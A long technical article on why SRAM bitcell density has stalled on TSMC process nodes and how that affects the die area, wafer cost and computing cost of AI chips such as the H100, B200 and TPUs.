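# Flat SRAM density, GPU design and the cost of AI compute

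## What SRAM does in an AI chip, and what has stopped shrinking

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory inside a processor. Chipmakers build it from the same transistors and in the same manufacturing steps as the arithmetic circuits, so every megabyte takes up room on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor. SRAM forms the caches and registers of graphics processing units (GPUs), which run most AI models, and the working memory of tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks.

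For decades, each new generation of manufacturing fitted more SRAM and more computing circuitry, or logic, into a square millimetre. Since about 2020, logic has kept shrinking, though more slowly than before, but SRAM has stopped. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, has a smallest SRAM cell with the same area in its 2025 process as in its 2020 one. AI chips contain a lot of SRAM, so this affects how designers lay them out and what AI computing costs.

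### One matrix multiplication through a GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-add steps on 2n² input numbers, so the chip uses each input n times. The time and energy this takes depend heavily on where each number is stored between uses.

Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes about 550 billion multiply-adds. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can do about 990 trillion operations per second on two-byte numbers, counting a multiply-add as two operations, so the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds. The matrices start out in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies beside the GPU in the same package, which deliver 3.35 terabytes per second. If the chip fetched both inputs from HBM for every multiply-add, it would move 2.2 terabytes, which would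 take about two thirds of a second, nearly 600 times as long as the arithmetic.

GPU software avoids this by dividing the result into tiles, for example of 128 by 128 numbers, and giving each tile to one of the H100's 132 cores. The GPU loads strips of the two matrices from HBM into the L2 cache, 50 megabytes of SRAM that all the cores share. Hardware manages this cache and tends to keep recently used data. Each core then copies the pieces it needs for its tile into its own shared memory, which is shared among that core's threads. This is up to 228 kilobytes of SRAM whose contents the programmer chooses. The core's matrix units read the pieces from there and add the products to running totals in the register file, another 256 kilobytes of SRAM and the closest to the arithmetic units. The totals for one tile take up 64 kilobytes and stay in the registers until the tile is complete, when the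 core sends the result back towards HBM.

Each number that reaches a core is now used in 128 multiply-adds, which cuts the traffic from 2.2 terabytes to 17 gigabytes. Moving that much data from HBM would still take 5 milliseconds, well over the time the arithmetic takes. The L2 cache reduces HBM traffic further because the cores work on neighbouring tiles at the same time, and those tiles use the same strips. One read from HBM can therefore supply about a dozen cores, which cuts HBM traffic to roughly 1.5 gigabytes and the transfer time to less than half a millisecond. Real programs fall short of these ideal figures, but arithmetic, rather than memory, now limits their speed.

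The saving in energy is just as large. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy needed to move one bit at 5 femtojoules over the wiring of a 5-nanometre die, about 2,000 across the small solder bumps that connect HBM, and about 10,000 for ordinary memory on a circuit board. At 2,000 femtojoules a bit, moving 2.2 terabytes takes 35 joules. An H100 running at its 700-watt limit uses less than one joule in the 1.1 milliseconds of arithmetic. The 5-femtojoule figure is optimistic for a big L2 cache, because, as the paper also notes, SRAM on the far side of a die takes more time or energy to reach than SRAM close by. But moving a bit from HBM takes 400 times as much energy as that figure, so SRAM would still use far less even over long wires.

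### The same job on a TPU

A TPU multiplies numbers in a grid of multiply-add circuits, 128 by 128 in most generations and 256 by 256 in recent ones. Numbers enter at the edge and pass from each circuit to its neighbour, so one read from SRAM supplies a whole row of the grid. The TPU's counterpart to a GPU's shared memory is vector memory (VMEM), which sits between HBM and the registers. Some generations, including TPU v4, add a larger block of SRAM called CMEM.

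A TPU differs from a GPU mainly in how this memory is managed. A GPU's L2 cache fills automatically as the program runs, whereas Google's compiler for the TPU decides in advance which blocks to copy from HBM into VMEM and when, so that the copying overlaps with the arithmetic. Software-managed memory like VMEM doesn't need tags, the extra SRAM a cache uses to record which addresses it holds.

Nigel Drego, chief technology officer of Quadric, which licenses AI processor designs, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* that AI workloads are regular enough for a compiler to plan, so inference processors can do without data caches and avoid much of the trouble with SRAM density and speed. Doing without caches saves the SRAM used for tags and avoids the fastest, most power-hungry SRAM, but it doesn't reduce the SRAM needed for data, which make up the bulk of any cache.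 A megabyte of weights (the numbers a model learned in training) takes as many memory cells in VMEM as in an L2 cache.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

How much SRAM helps also depends on the workload. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs in two phases. In the first phase, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The prompt's tokens form a matrix, so the chip multiplies one matrix by another and the reuse described above applies in full. Training uses similarly large matrices.

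During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For a single user, the chip uses each weight it reads from HBM in one multiply-add, then doesn't need it again until the next token. A large model's weights take up a hundred gigabytes or more, so they can't stay in a 50-megabyte L2 cache between tokens. Operators get some reuse by serving many users together, since all of them need the same weights.

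That remedy does not work for the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, because each user has a separate one. The model rereads it at every decode step. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model from 2024, the KV cache takes about 320 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. The H100's entire L2 cache could hold the KV cache for about 160 tokens, roughly a paragraph, while a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs more than 3 gigabytes. Daryl Seitzer, who manages embedded-memory products at the design-software company Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that KV cache bandwidth becomes the bottleneck when language models run. Ramin Farjadrad, the head of Eliyan, told the same publication that processors often do useful work only 20 percent of the time because they are waiting for memory. Eliyan sells links between chips, so it has a commercial interest in that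 claim, but the arithmetic of decode also suggests that memory is the bottleneck.

On-chip SRAM of the usual size therefore helps most in prefill and training. Decode depends much more on HBM, and a few more megabytes of cache would make little difference.

### Bitcells, macros and nodes

SRAM stores each bit in a bitcell, a circuit that usually has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, each feeding its output to the other's input, and this loop holds a 0 or a 1 while the power is on. The other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. DRAM, the memory inside HBM, uses one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it is more compact. But TSMC's *Memory*, a summary of the company's research, puts it at about ten times slower than SRAM.

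Engineers measure the area of a bitcell in square micrometres. A block of working SRAM, called a macro, also contains the circuits that select, read and write the cells. Macro density is therefore the figure that matters to a chip designer, and it is measured in megabits per square millimetre. Logic density measures how much computing circuitry fits in the same area. A process node is a generation of manufacturing, such as TSMC's N5, N3 and N2. The number in each name once referred to a length on the chip in nanometres, but it has long been only a label.

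### Where the shrinking stopped

Gopi Ranganathan of the design-software company Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that SRAM density rose by 50 to 100 percent per node from the 65-nanometre generation to the 5-nanometre one. That pace ended with TSMC's N3. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), a report from the industry's main conference on transistors, found that TSMC's densest bitcell shrank by 5 percent in the first version of N3 and did not shrink in N3E, the relaxed version that followed. The table also includes TSMC's own figure for N2.

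| Process node | Volume production | High-density bitcell (µm²) | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 | baseline |
| N3 (first version) | late 2022 | 0.0199 | 1.6 to 1.7 times N5 |
| N3E | late 2023 | 0.021 | 1.6 to 1.7 times N5 |
| N2 | late 2025 | 0.021 | more than 1.15 times N3 (whole-chip figure) |

WikiChip Fuse describes the gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times as chip-level transistor scaling, but that figure applies to logic, and a chip that also contains SRAM gains less.

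Bitcells are physically hard to shrink because each one must hold its bit during a read and let it be overwritten during a write, which requires closely matched transistor strengths. Dayo and colleagues explain that manufacturing tolerances upset this match as transistors approach atomic dimensions, whereas logic is less affected because every stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1.

N2 did increase SRAM density modestly. TSMC reports a macro density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous node, and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) puts the gain at 12 percent. Some press reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, gave N2's bitcell area as 0.0175 square micrometres, but TSMC's own paper gives 0.021.

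With the cell unchanged, the gain had to come from the circuits around it. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, quotes TSMC's engineers on how they achieved it. The cells in a column share a wire, the bitline, through which the macro reads them. Idle cells leak a little current onto the bitline, and if the column is too long, the leakage masks the signal from the cell being read. TSMC's older transistors allowed at most 256 cells per bitline. N2's nanosheet transistors have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current and allow 512, so the same number of cells needs fewer read and write circuits. Longer bitlines have more resistance and capacitance, so TSMC had to add circuits at the far end of the array to compensate.

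This source of improvement could raise density by a quarter at most, even if every surrounding circuit were removed. At 0.021 square micrometres each, the cells for one megabyte cover about 0.17 square millimetres. At 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, the whole macro covers 0.21, so the cells already fill four fifths of it or slightly more. Most caches will not reach 38.1. Another 2-nanometre SRAM from TSMC, which appears in the VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026), comes to 37.4, and designers often choose larger cells for speed.

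Switching manufacturers would not help much. LaPedus reports that Intel's 18A process also has a high-density cell of 0.021 square micrometres, and a faster one of 0.023. According to IEEE Spectrum, Intel's densest macro holds 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, the same as TSMC's. Intel's density rose by up to 23 percent, but from a lower starting point than TSMC's.

TSMC's upcoming A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. In its abstract in the *2026 IEEE/JSAP Symposium on VLSI Technology & Circuits*, TSMC promises 8 to 10 percent more chip density than N2P, an improved N2, with gate density unchanged and mass production from the fourth quarter of 2026. The abstract gives no figure for SRAM, but a smaller bitcell would be a surprise because the gates themselves do not shrink.

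A14, due in 2028, may bring the first real reduction in SRAM bitcell area since N5. Its bitcell measures less than 0.017 square micrometres, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report on a paper that TSMC will present on 12 December 2026. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* calculates that this would be over 19 percent smaller than N2's bitcell, which would fit at least 23 percent more cells in the same area. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* lists A14's logic density at 1.23 times that of N2, so SRAM and logic would shrink by about the same proportion for one generation.

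Caution is warranted because press reports before the conference also gave a smaller size for the N2 bitcell than TSMC's later paper did. According to Semiconductor Engineering, SRAM in wide use has tended to fall short of the figures published beforehand. Even with A14, SRAM would still lag well behind logic. Multiplying the gains in logic from N5 to A14 (1.6, 1.15 and 1.23) gives a factor of about 2.3 over eight years, compared with 1.24 or a little more for the bitcell.

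Dayo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the cost per byte of SRAM had flattened and that no plan in sight would lower it much within five years. A14 would lower that cost only if the price of a wafer rises by a smaller percentage than the number of cells on it. But people who buy AI chips pay for computing, and SRAM is only part of the die, so the effect of flat SRAM density on the cost of AI computing depends on how large that part is. A bitcell that never shrinks again would scarcely matter on a chip that is nearly all logic, but it would cancel most of the benefit of a new node on a chip that is mostly SRAM.

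## How flat SRAM changes the density and cost of a whole chip

Besides logic and SRAM, a die contains analog and input-output circuits, which connect it to other chips. These circuits barely shrink from node to node because they have to handle voltages and currents of a given size, and smaller transistors help little with that.

Let l, s and a be the shares of the old die that logic, SRAM and the analog group take up. Let kL, kS and kA be the density gain of each on the new node. If a designer moves the same circuits to the new node, the new die covers this fraction of the old area:

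l/kL + s/kS + a/kA

The gain in chip density is one divided by that fraction. TSMC advertises such a gain for each node, assuming a hypothetical chip of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog, according to Shilov's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* (2022). Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives the same mix.

Suppose logic becomes 1.6 times denser, as it did from N5 to N3E, and nothing else changes. Logic shrinks from 50 percent of the old die's area to 31.25 percent, while SRAM stays at 30 percent and analog circuits at 20 percent. The new die has 81.25 percent of the old area, so the chip as a whole is 1.23 times denser. If SRAM had also become 1.6 times denser, it would take up 18.75 percent of the old area, and the whole die would take up 70 percent, making the chip 1.43 times denser. The die is therefore 16 percent larger than it would have been if SRAM had scaled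 with logic.

The SRAM share also grows, from 30 percent of the die to 37 percent after this shrink and 43 percent after another like it. The second shrink improves chip density by only 1.17 times, because less of the die is logic. The SRAM and analog circuits continue to take up half of the original area, so the total density gain can never exceed 2 times, however often logic shrinks. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs in parallel, has the same form.

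WikiChip Fuse worked through a similar case without analog circuits, a chip of 10 billion transistors with 40 percent of them in SRAM. The SRAM takes up 17.6 percent of the chip's area on TSMC's older N16 process, 22.5 percent on N5 and nearly 30 percent on N3. SRAM packs transistors more tightly than logic does, so its share of the area is smaller than its share of the transistors.

On a chip with 4 percent SRAM and 76 percent logic, the same shrink raises density by a factor of 1.40 instead of 1.43, so flat SRAM makes the die only 2 percent larger. If analog circuits stay at 20 percent of the chip, each additional ten percentage points of SRAM make the new die about 5 percent larger.

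These penalties assume that SRAM would otherwise have shrunk as much as logic, which is optimistic. Cadence reported that TSMC's early targets for N3 were density gains of 1.7 times for logic, 1.2 times for SRAM and 1.1 times for analog circuits. Measured against that SRAM target, flat SRAM makes the 50/30/20 chip about 7 percent larger rather than 16 percent.

### Testing the formula on TSMC's own figures

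For N3E, Cadence gives a logic density 1.6 times that of N5 and a chip density 1.3 times as high. The formula gives a chip-density gain of 1.23 if SRAM and analog circuits stay flat. An analog gain of 1.1, TSMC's early target for N3, would raise that to 1.26, which rounds to 1.3. Alternatively, TSMC may apply the 50/30/20 mix to the new die rather than the old one. The chip-density gain would then be the weighted average of the three gains, 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2, which is exactly 1.3.

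N2 is a better test because its SRAM did improve. TSMC puts N2P, an improved version of N2, at 1.2 times the logic density of N3E and 1.15 times the chip density. With SRAM and analog circuits flat, the formula gives a chip-density gain of only 1.09. Including the gain of 1.1 in macro density that TSMC reports for N2 raises the result to 1.12, and also including an analog gain of 1.1 raises it to 1.15. In 2022, Shilov reported that TSMC was promising a chip-density gain of just over 1.1 for N2, close to what the formula gives for flat SRAM.

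Some comparisons overstate N2's gain in SRAM density. Tom's Hardware lists 38 megabits per square millimetre for N2 and 31.8 for N3E, a ratio of 1.2. The N3E figure is WikiChip Fuse's estimate, and it counts binary megabits, which are 5 percent larger than ordinary ones. In ordinary megabits it is 33.3, so the ratio is closer to 1.14.

The formula can also be used to check the reports that SRAM will shrink again in TSMC's A14 process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* quotes TSMC's Kevin Zhang as promising at least 1.2 times the chip density of N2. With A14's logic gain of 1.23, flat SRAM and an analog gain of 1.1, the formula gives only 1.13. Reaching 1.2 requires SRAM to improve about as much as logic, as the reported bitcell area implies. If TSMC still uses the same mix of logic, SRAM and analog, its chip-density promise is evidence for the smaller cell, independent of press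 reports of its size.

From N5 to N2, logic has become about 1.9 times denser and SRAM about 1.1 times. The 50/30/20 chip becomes 1.36 times denser, compared with 1.62 times if SRAM had kept up with logic, so the accumulated penalty is a factor of 1.19. If A14 turns out as promised, the penalty will stay near that level. For the chip with 4 percent SRAM, the penalty from N5 to N2 is between 2 and 3 percent.

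### Apple's A14 chip

Apple's A14, a 2020 phone processor unrelated to TSMC's A14 process, was the first well-known case of a chip falling short of its expected density. TSMC claimed that N5, the process Apple used, would be 1.8 times as dense as N7, the node before it. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) found that Apple achieved only a 1.49-fold increase, with 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres, and attributed the shortfall to SRAM, whose density had increased only 1.35-fold.

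SemiAnalysis cites TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap as saying that a typical phone processor is 60 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 10 percent analog and input-output. With density gains of 1.8 times for logic, 1.35 times for SRAM and none for the rest, the formula gives an overall gain of 1.53 times, close to the 1.49 Apple achieved. Even if SRAM had also become 1.8 times denser, the overall gain would have been only 1.67 times, because the analog and input-output circuits did not shrink. By this estimate, SRAM explains a little under half of the gap between 1.8 and 1.49.

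Angstronomics argues that TSMC's 1.8 figure was never a good measure of N5's gain in logic density. It took the dimensions of logic cells from microscope images of Apple's A15, another N5 chip, and calculated a logic density of 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre, only 1.52 times that of N7. TSMC had based its claim on the layout of an Arm processor core, which engineers can make smaller by accepting a lower speed. If logic density really rose by only 1.52 times, SRAM isn't needed to explain Apple's result.

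However, putting 1.52 into the formula gives a chip gain of 1.39, which is less than Apple achieved. The A14 was also a new design rather than a shrunken copy of its predecessor, so its mix of circuits may have changed. The result is consistent with the formula, but we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall was due to SRAM.

### Wafer prices and the cost of a megabyte

Whether a denser node saves money also depends on the price of a wafer, which TSMC doesn't publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses median estimates of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer (range $16,000 to $19,000) and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one (range $17,000 to $22,000).

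Reports disagree on the price of N2. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a report that N2 costs 10 to 20 percent more than N3, or $22,000 to $24,000 if N3 costs $20,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report of a price above $30,000.

In August 2026, 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* gave N2 a starting price of $30,000 and a premium of 10 to 20 percent over N3. Both can be right only if an N3 wafer now costs $25,000 or more. That is possible, because TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) forecast a 15 percent increase in the second half of 2026, which would raise the top of Epoch AI's range to about $25,000. The lower N2 price therefore fits 2025 better, and $30,000 fits late 2026.

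The table shows what the same circuits cost on each node at these prices, before losses to defects or at the wafer's edge. The mixed-chip figures use TSMC's chip-density gains of 1.3 and 1.15. The SRAM figures use the density of TSMC's densest macros, which is 38.1 megabits per square millimetre on N2 and 34.6 on the two older nodes.

| Process node | Wafer price | Same logic (N5 = 1) | Same mixed chip (N5 = 1) | One megabyte of SRAM |
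|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | $17,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.7 cents |
| N3E | $20,000 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 6.5 cents |
| N2, lower price | $23,000 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 6.8 cents |
| N2, higher price | $30,000 | 0.89 | 1.15 | 8.9 cents |

Moving from N5 to N3E made logic 29 percent cheaper but SRAM 14 percent more expensive. When a bitcell doesn't shrink, the cost of each megabyte rises in proportion to the wafer price. At $23,000 per wafer, the mixed chip is no cheaper on N2 than on N3E, and at $30,000 it costs more than it did on N5. Buyers still get faster and more efficient transistors, which can justify the price.

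The last row makes N2 look a little too expensive relative to N5 because it compares a 2026 price with an older N5 price. Van Gerven (2025), in *TSMC to raise advanced-process prices by up to 10 percent*, reported that prices for AI chips would rise by up to 10 percent in 2026 on both N5 and N3. If the full increase brought N5 to $19,250, the mixed chip would cost 4 percent more on N2 than on N5, instead of 15 percent. Further increases are likely, and TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reports that they will begin in 2027.

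SRAM is now cheapest per megabyte on the oldest node in the table. In 2022, Tom's Hardware predicted in *TSMC's 3nm Node* that flat SRAM would make processors larger and more expensive, and suggested putting big caches on separate dies made with a cheaper process.

In absolute terms, though, SRAM costs very little. At N5 prices, 100 megabytes take about $6 of silicon. A real cache takes up more area than the densest macros, but it still costs little compared with a data-centre GPU. The bigger drawback is usually that SRAM takes up area that other circuits could use.

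### Defects and spare columns

Manufacturing defects raise the cost of each working die. If a single defect ruins a die, and defects fall at random, the fraction of good dies, called the yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Yield therefore falls as dies get larger. Epoch AI puts yields on advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent, depending on area, and assumes 40 to 70 percent for the large dies of Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU.

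The lower yield of larger dies could make the penalty for flat SRAM worse than the area suggests. Take a 400-square-millimetre die with the 50/30/20 mix. After the shrink it covers 325 square millimetres with flat SRAM, or 280 if SRAM had shrunk as much as logic. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields would be 72 and 76 percent. A good die would then cost 21 percent more with flat SRAM, compared with 16 percent more from the difference in area alone.

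Chipmakers can repair most defects in SRAM. An SRAM macro is an array of identical columns, so its designer can add a few spares. When a test finds a bad column, the chip stores that column's address and switches a spare into its place. IEEE's *Yield-enhancement Redundancy* traces the technique to memory manufacturing, where one bad cell could otherwise make a whole die unusable. Sinha, in *Built-in Self-repair for OpenRAM Memories*, calls self-repair standard practice. Siemens' *Are you wasting your SRAM memory redundancy* (2017) explains that spare rows slow access to the memory, which is why designers use spare columns much more often.

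Repair removes the extra penalty in this example. The additional 45 square millimetres are all SRAM, so if spares can fix every defect there, both versions of the die have the same 81 percent yield, and the cost of flat SRAM goes back to 16 percent. Repair is somewhat less effective in real memories. *Redundancy Yield Model for SRAMs* points out that some defects, such as short circuits, can't be repaired, and that a block with more defects than spares is also lost.

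Large chips need this repair. TSMC's *Logic*, a collection of the company's research abstracts, reports a yield of roughly 90 percent or better for 32-megabyte test memories on N2. If that is the yield before repair, about a third of dies with four such memories would fail from SRAM defects alone.

Logic is harder to repair because neighbouring circuits do different jobs, and a spare for one can't replace another. *A Yield Improvement Methodology Based on Logic Redundant Repair*, by Kurimoto, Matsushima and colleagues at the chipmaker Renesas, describes the area that spare logic takes up as a large issue in actual products. GPUs partly avoid this problem because they repeat the same core many times. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 cores, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a defective core can still be usable. But a spare core is much bigger than a spare column of memory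 cells. After accounting for defects, a square millimetre of SRAM therefore tends to cost less than one of logic.

### Shrinking the die or filling the reticle

How much this affects the buyer of an AI chip depends on how the designer uses a denser process. If the designer keeps the same circuits and makes the die smaller, flat SRAM raises only the cost of the die, which is a small part of the cost of an AI chip.

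Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two compute dies cost about $900, the HBM $2,900, packaging $1,100, and failures during packaging about $1,000. If flat SRAM raised the cost of dies like these by 16 percent, it would add about $145, or a little over 2 percent of the manufacturing cost. With an SRAM share of 4 percent, it would add less than $20. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's AI chips, where compute dies made up only 13 to 14 percent of spending on components in 2024 and 2025, while memory rose from 52 to 63 percent.

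Designers of the largest AI chips usually instead make each die about as large as manufacturing allows and use a denser process to fit more circuits into it. The reticle limit, the largest area that one lithography exposure can print, is a little over 800 square millimetres, and each of the B200's two dies is close to it.

On a die of fixed size, higher chip density raises throughput if the designer adds logic, SRAM and input-output circuits in proportion. For the 50/30/20 chip, throughput rises by a factor of 1.23 instead of 1.43. The buyer gets 14 percent less computing from a package that still needs its HBM, packaging and power supply. If the package costs the same either way, each unit of computing costs 16 percent more. That is about seven times the effect of shrinking the die, because the whole B200 package costs about seven times as much as its compute dies.

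The 16 percent penalty is an upper estimate, because a faster chip would probably need more HBM to supply it with data. If spending on HBM rises in proportion to throughput, HBM costs the same per unit of computing whether or not SRAM shrinks, and the penalty falls to roughly 7 percent at the B200's costs. It would be smaller still if power or cooling, rather than the number of circuits, limited the chip's speed.

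The designer can also avoid part of the loss by not adding SRAM. If the SRAM and analog circuits stay as they are and the logic fills the same half of the die, the chip has 1.6 times as much logic. If SRAM had shrunk too, the chip would have had room for 1.96 times as much. Each unit of logic also has 37.5 percent less SRAM, so the chip may have to fetch more data from HBM, and the extra arithmetic units may spend part of their time waiting for it.

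On a full-reticle die with only 4 percent SRAM, by contrast, the penalty is about 2 percent even if the designer adds SRAM in proportion.

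## How much of a GPU or TPU die is SRAM

Nvidia publishes how many megabytes of SRAM its GPUs have, but not how much of the die that SRAM covers. Estimates for large GPUs range from under 4 percent to about 30 percent. They differ partly because they use different figures for the area of a megabyte, and partly because some count only the arrays of memory cells while others include the circuits that control the arrays and connect them to the cores. The penalty for flat SRAM after the move from N5 to N3E is 2 percent of the die's area at the lowest estimate and 16 percent at the highest.

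### The smallest possible share

The published capacities set a lower limit on the amount of SRAM in an H100. The chip has 132 working cores, each with 256 kilobytes of registers. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) lists up to 256 kilobytes more per core for shared memory and the L1 cache, a small cache that serves only that core. That makes 66 megabytes in the cores, and the 50-megabyte L2 cache brings the total to 116 megabytes.

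WikiChip Fuse estimates that N3E has an SRAM density of 31.8 binary megabits per square millimetre. The estimate also applies to the H100, because Nvidia uses a variant of N5, which has the same bitcell as N3E. At that density, the H100's 116 megabytes of SRAM would take up 29 of the die's 814 square millimetres, or 3.6 percent. Including the parts that Nvidia switches off, the die has 144 cores and 60 megabytes of L2, and the SRAM in the cores and L2 would take up 33 square millimetres, or 4.1 percent.

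Estimates for chips made on 7-nanometre processes need a different density figure. *CMOS+X* (Waqar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) models SRAM for a GPU cache with a bitcell of 0.0262 square micrometres. In its model, a 256-kilobyte bank, which is a block with its own access circuits, occupies about 0.08 square millimetres, or 25 binary megabits per square millimetre.

The table applies these two densities to several chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the capacities of the A100, the H100's predecessor. Each B200 core has another 256 kilobytes of tensor memory, which holds running totals for the matrix units. The capacities of GB202, Nvidia's largest gaming and workstation die, come from Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single processor that covers most of a silicon wafer.

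| Chip | SRAM counted | Total (MB) | Minimum area (mm²) | Die area (mm²) | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (7 nm) | 108 cores × 448 KB, 40 MB of L2 | 87 | 28 | 826 | 3.4% |
| H100 | 132 cores × 512 KB, 50 MB of L2 | 116 | 29 | 814 | 3.6% |
| B200 | 148 cores × 768 KB, 126 MB of L2 | 237 | 60 | about 1,600 (two dies) | 3.7% |
| GB202 | 192 cores × 384 KB, 128 MB of L2 | 200 | 50 | 750 | 6.7% |
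| TPU v4 (7 nm) | VMEM and CMEM | 160 | 51 | about 590 | 9% |
| WSE-3 | 900,000 cores × 48 KB | 42,000 | 10,600 | 46,225 | 23% |

The TPU v4 figures come from Google's paper on the chip, Jouppi (2023), which reports that the A100's die is about 40 percent larger than the TPU's. It also reports that the A100 has 27 megabytes of registers, while TPU v4 has 0.25 megabytes. Registers are the hardest kind of SRAM to pack densely, so the A100's actual SRAM share probably exceeds its minimum by a larger factor than the TPU's does.

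Published capacities also leave out some SRAM. Vendors seldom list instruction caches, which hold the program rather than the data. Chips and Cheese timed program loops of increasing length on GB202 and inferred from the slowdowns that each core has an instruction cache of about 128 kilobytes and four smaller ones of about 32 kilobytes each. Across 192 cores, these caches add about 48 megabytes, which raises GB202's minimum SRAM share from 6.7 to 8.3 percent.

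### Area models of the A100

Computer architects estimate a chip's area by modelling each part. They count transistors in open-source designs to estimate the area of the arithmetic units. For caches, they use CACTI, a program that works out a memory's layout from its capacity, word width and number of ports (connections for reading or writing), and then scale the result to the chip's manufacturing process. They take the areas of the HBM interfaces from annotated photographs of real dies.

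A model of this type estimates the A100's total die area to within 5.1 percent, and that of AMD's MI210, a data-centre GPU from 2022, to within 8.1 percent. SRAM's share of the die can be calculated from how much the modelled die grows when SRAM is added. Increasing the A100's L2 cache from 10 to 40 megabytes makes the modelled die 9.6 percent larger, and increasing it from 40 to 80 megabytes makes it another 11.7 percent larger. Both steps imply that the A100's actual 40 megabytes of L2 cache take up about 12 percent of the die, or 97 square millimetres.

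The same method works for the memory inside the cores. Raising shared memory and L1 from 64 to 192 kilobytes per core adds 5.8 percent to the die, and raising them from 192 to 1,024 adds 28.8 percent. The A100's 192 kilobytes per core therefore take up 7 to 8 percent of the die. If registers take as much area per kilobyte, they add another 9 to 11 percent, and the total SRAM share is about 30 percent, roughly eight times the minimum.

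*LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modelled the A100 with different tools. It estimated the area of the arithmetic units by running circuit designs through an open 7-nanometre design kit, and the area of the SRAM with a newer cache model. The estimated areas of the die and of a single core were within 7 percent of the reported areas.

They also found that enlarging the L2 cache from 40 megabytes to a gigabyte with ordinary SRAM would greatly increase the chip's area. The size of the increase depends on the area per megabyte. At the density of Waqar and colleagues' bank, a gigabyte takes 330 square millimetres, which is a large part of a die. At the 2.4 square millimetres per megabyte implied by the first A100 model, it takes about 2,500 square millimetres, or three dies at the reticle limit.

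An accurate total is weak evidence for the SRAM share, because errors in different parts can cancel out. In the first model they partly cancel because the overhead is calculated by subtracting the area of the modelled parts of a core from the core's area in annotated photographs. If the model makes shared memory too large, the overhead comes out smaller and the core still has the right size.

An older model shows how far off estimates of the SRAM share can be. *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (Prajapati, Rajopadhye and colleagues, 2017) measured a photograph of the GTX 980, a 28-nanometre gaming GPU. It attributed 105 of the chip's 398 square millimetres to the L2 cache, and calculated that the chip would shrink to 237 square millimetres without its L1 and L2 caches. By that calculation, caches made up 40 percent of the die.

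But the GTX 980's L2 holds only 2 megabytes. Prajapati and colleagues quote bitcell areas of 0.127 to 0.155 square micrometres for the process, so the L2's cells cover 2.1 to 2.6 square millimetres. The region they outlined is at least 40 times larger, so most of it must be something else, probably graphics circuits and the network that connects the cores to the cache.

CACTI gave nearly the same area for the L2 cache, 98 square millimetres, but only because Prajapati and colleagues assumed eight separate read ports, which make memory cells much larger. Their complete model then predicted the area of a second GPU, the Titan X, to within 2 percent. Its prediction of total area was more accurate than either A100 model's, even though the area it gave for the L2 cache can hardly all be SRAM.

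### Photographs and floorplans

Photographs of newer Nvidia dies have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* describes an annotated picture with the L2 cache in the middle of the die, in blocks of 2 megabytes. Such a picture shows where the cache is, but an outline around a block also includes control circuits and some wiring. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) examines the B200 die in more detail, and TechInsights sells the block areas to subscribers.

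Google has been more open about its TPUs. The first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip that Google began using in 2015, kept its working data in a 24-megabyte memory called the Unified Buffer. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) estimates that cutting the buffer to 14 megabytes would free about 10 percent of the die. If area is proportional to capacity, the whole buffer took up about 24 percent. In Google's floorplan, all the data buffers together take up 37 percent of the die and arithmetic takes up 30 percent.

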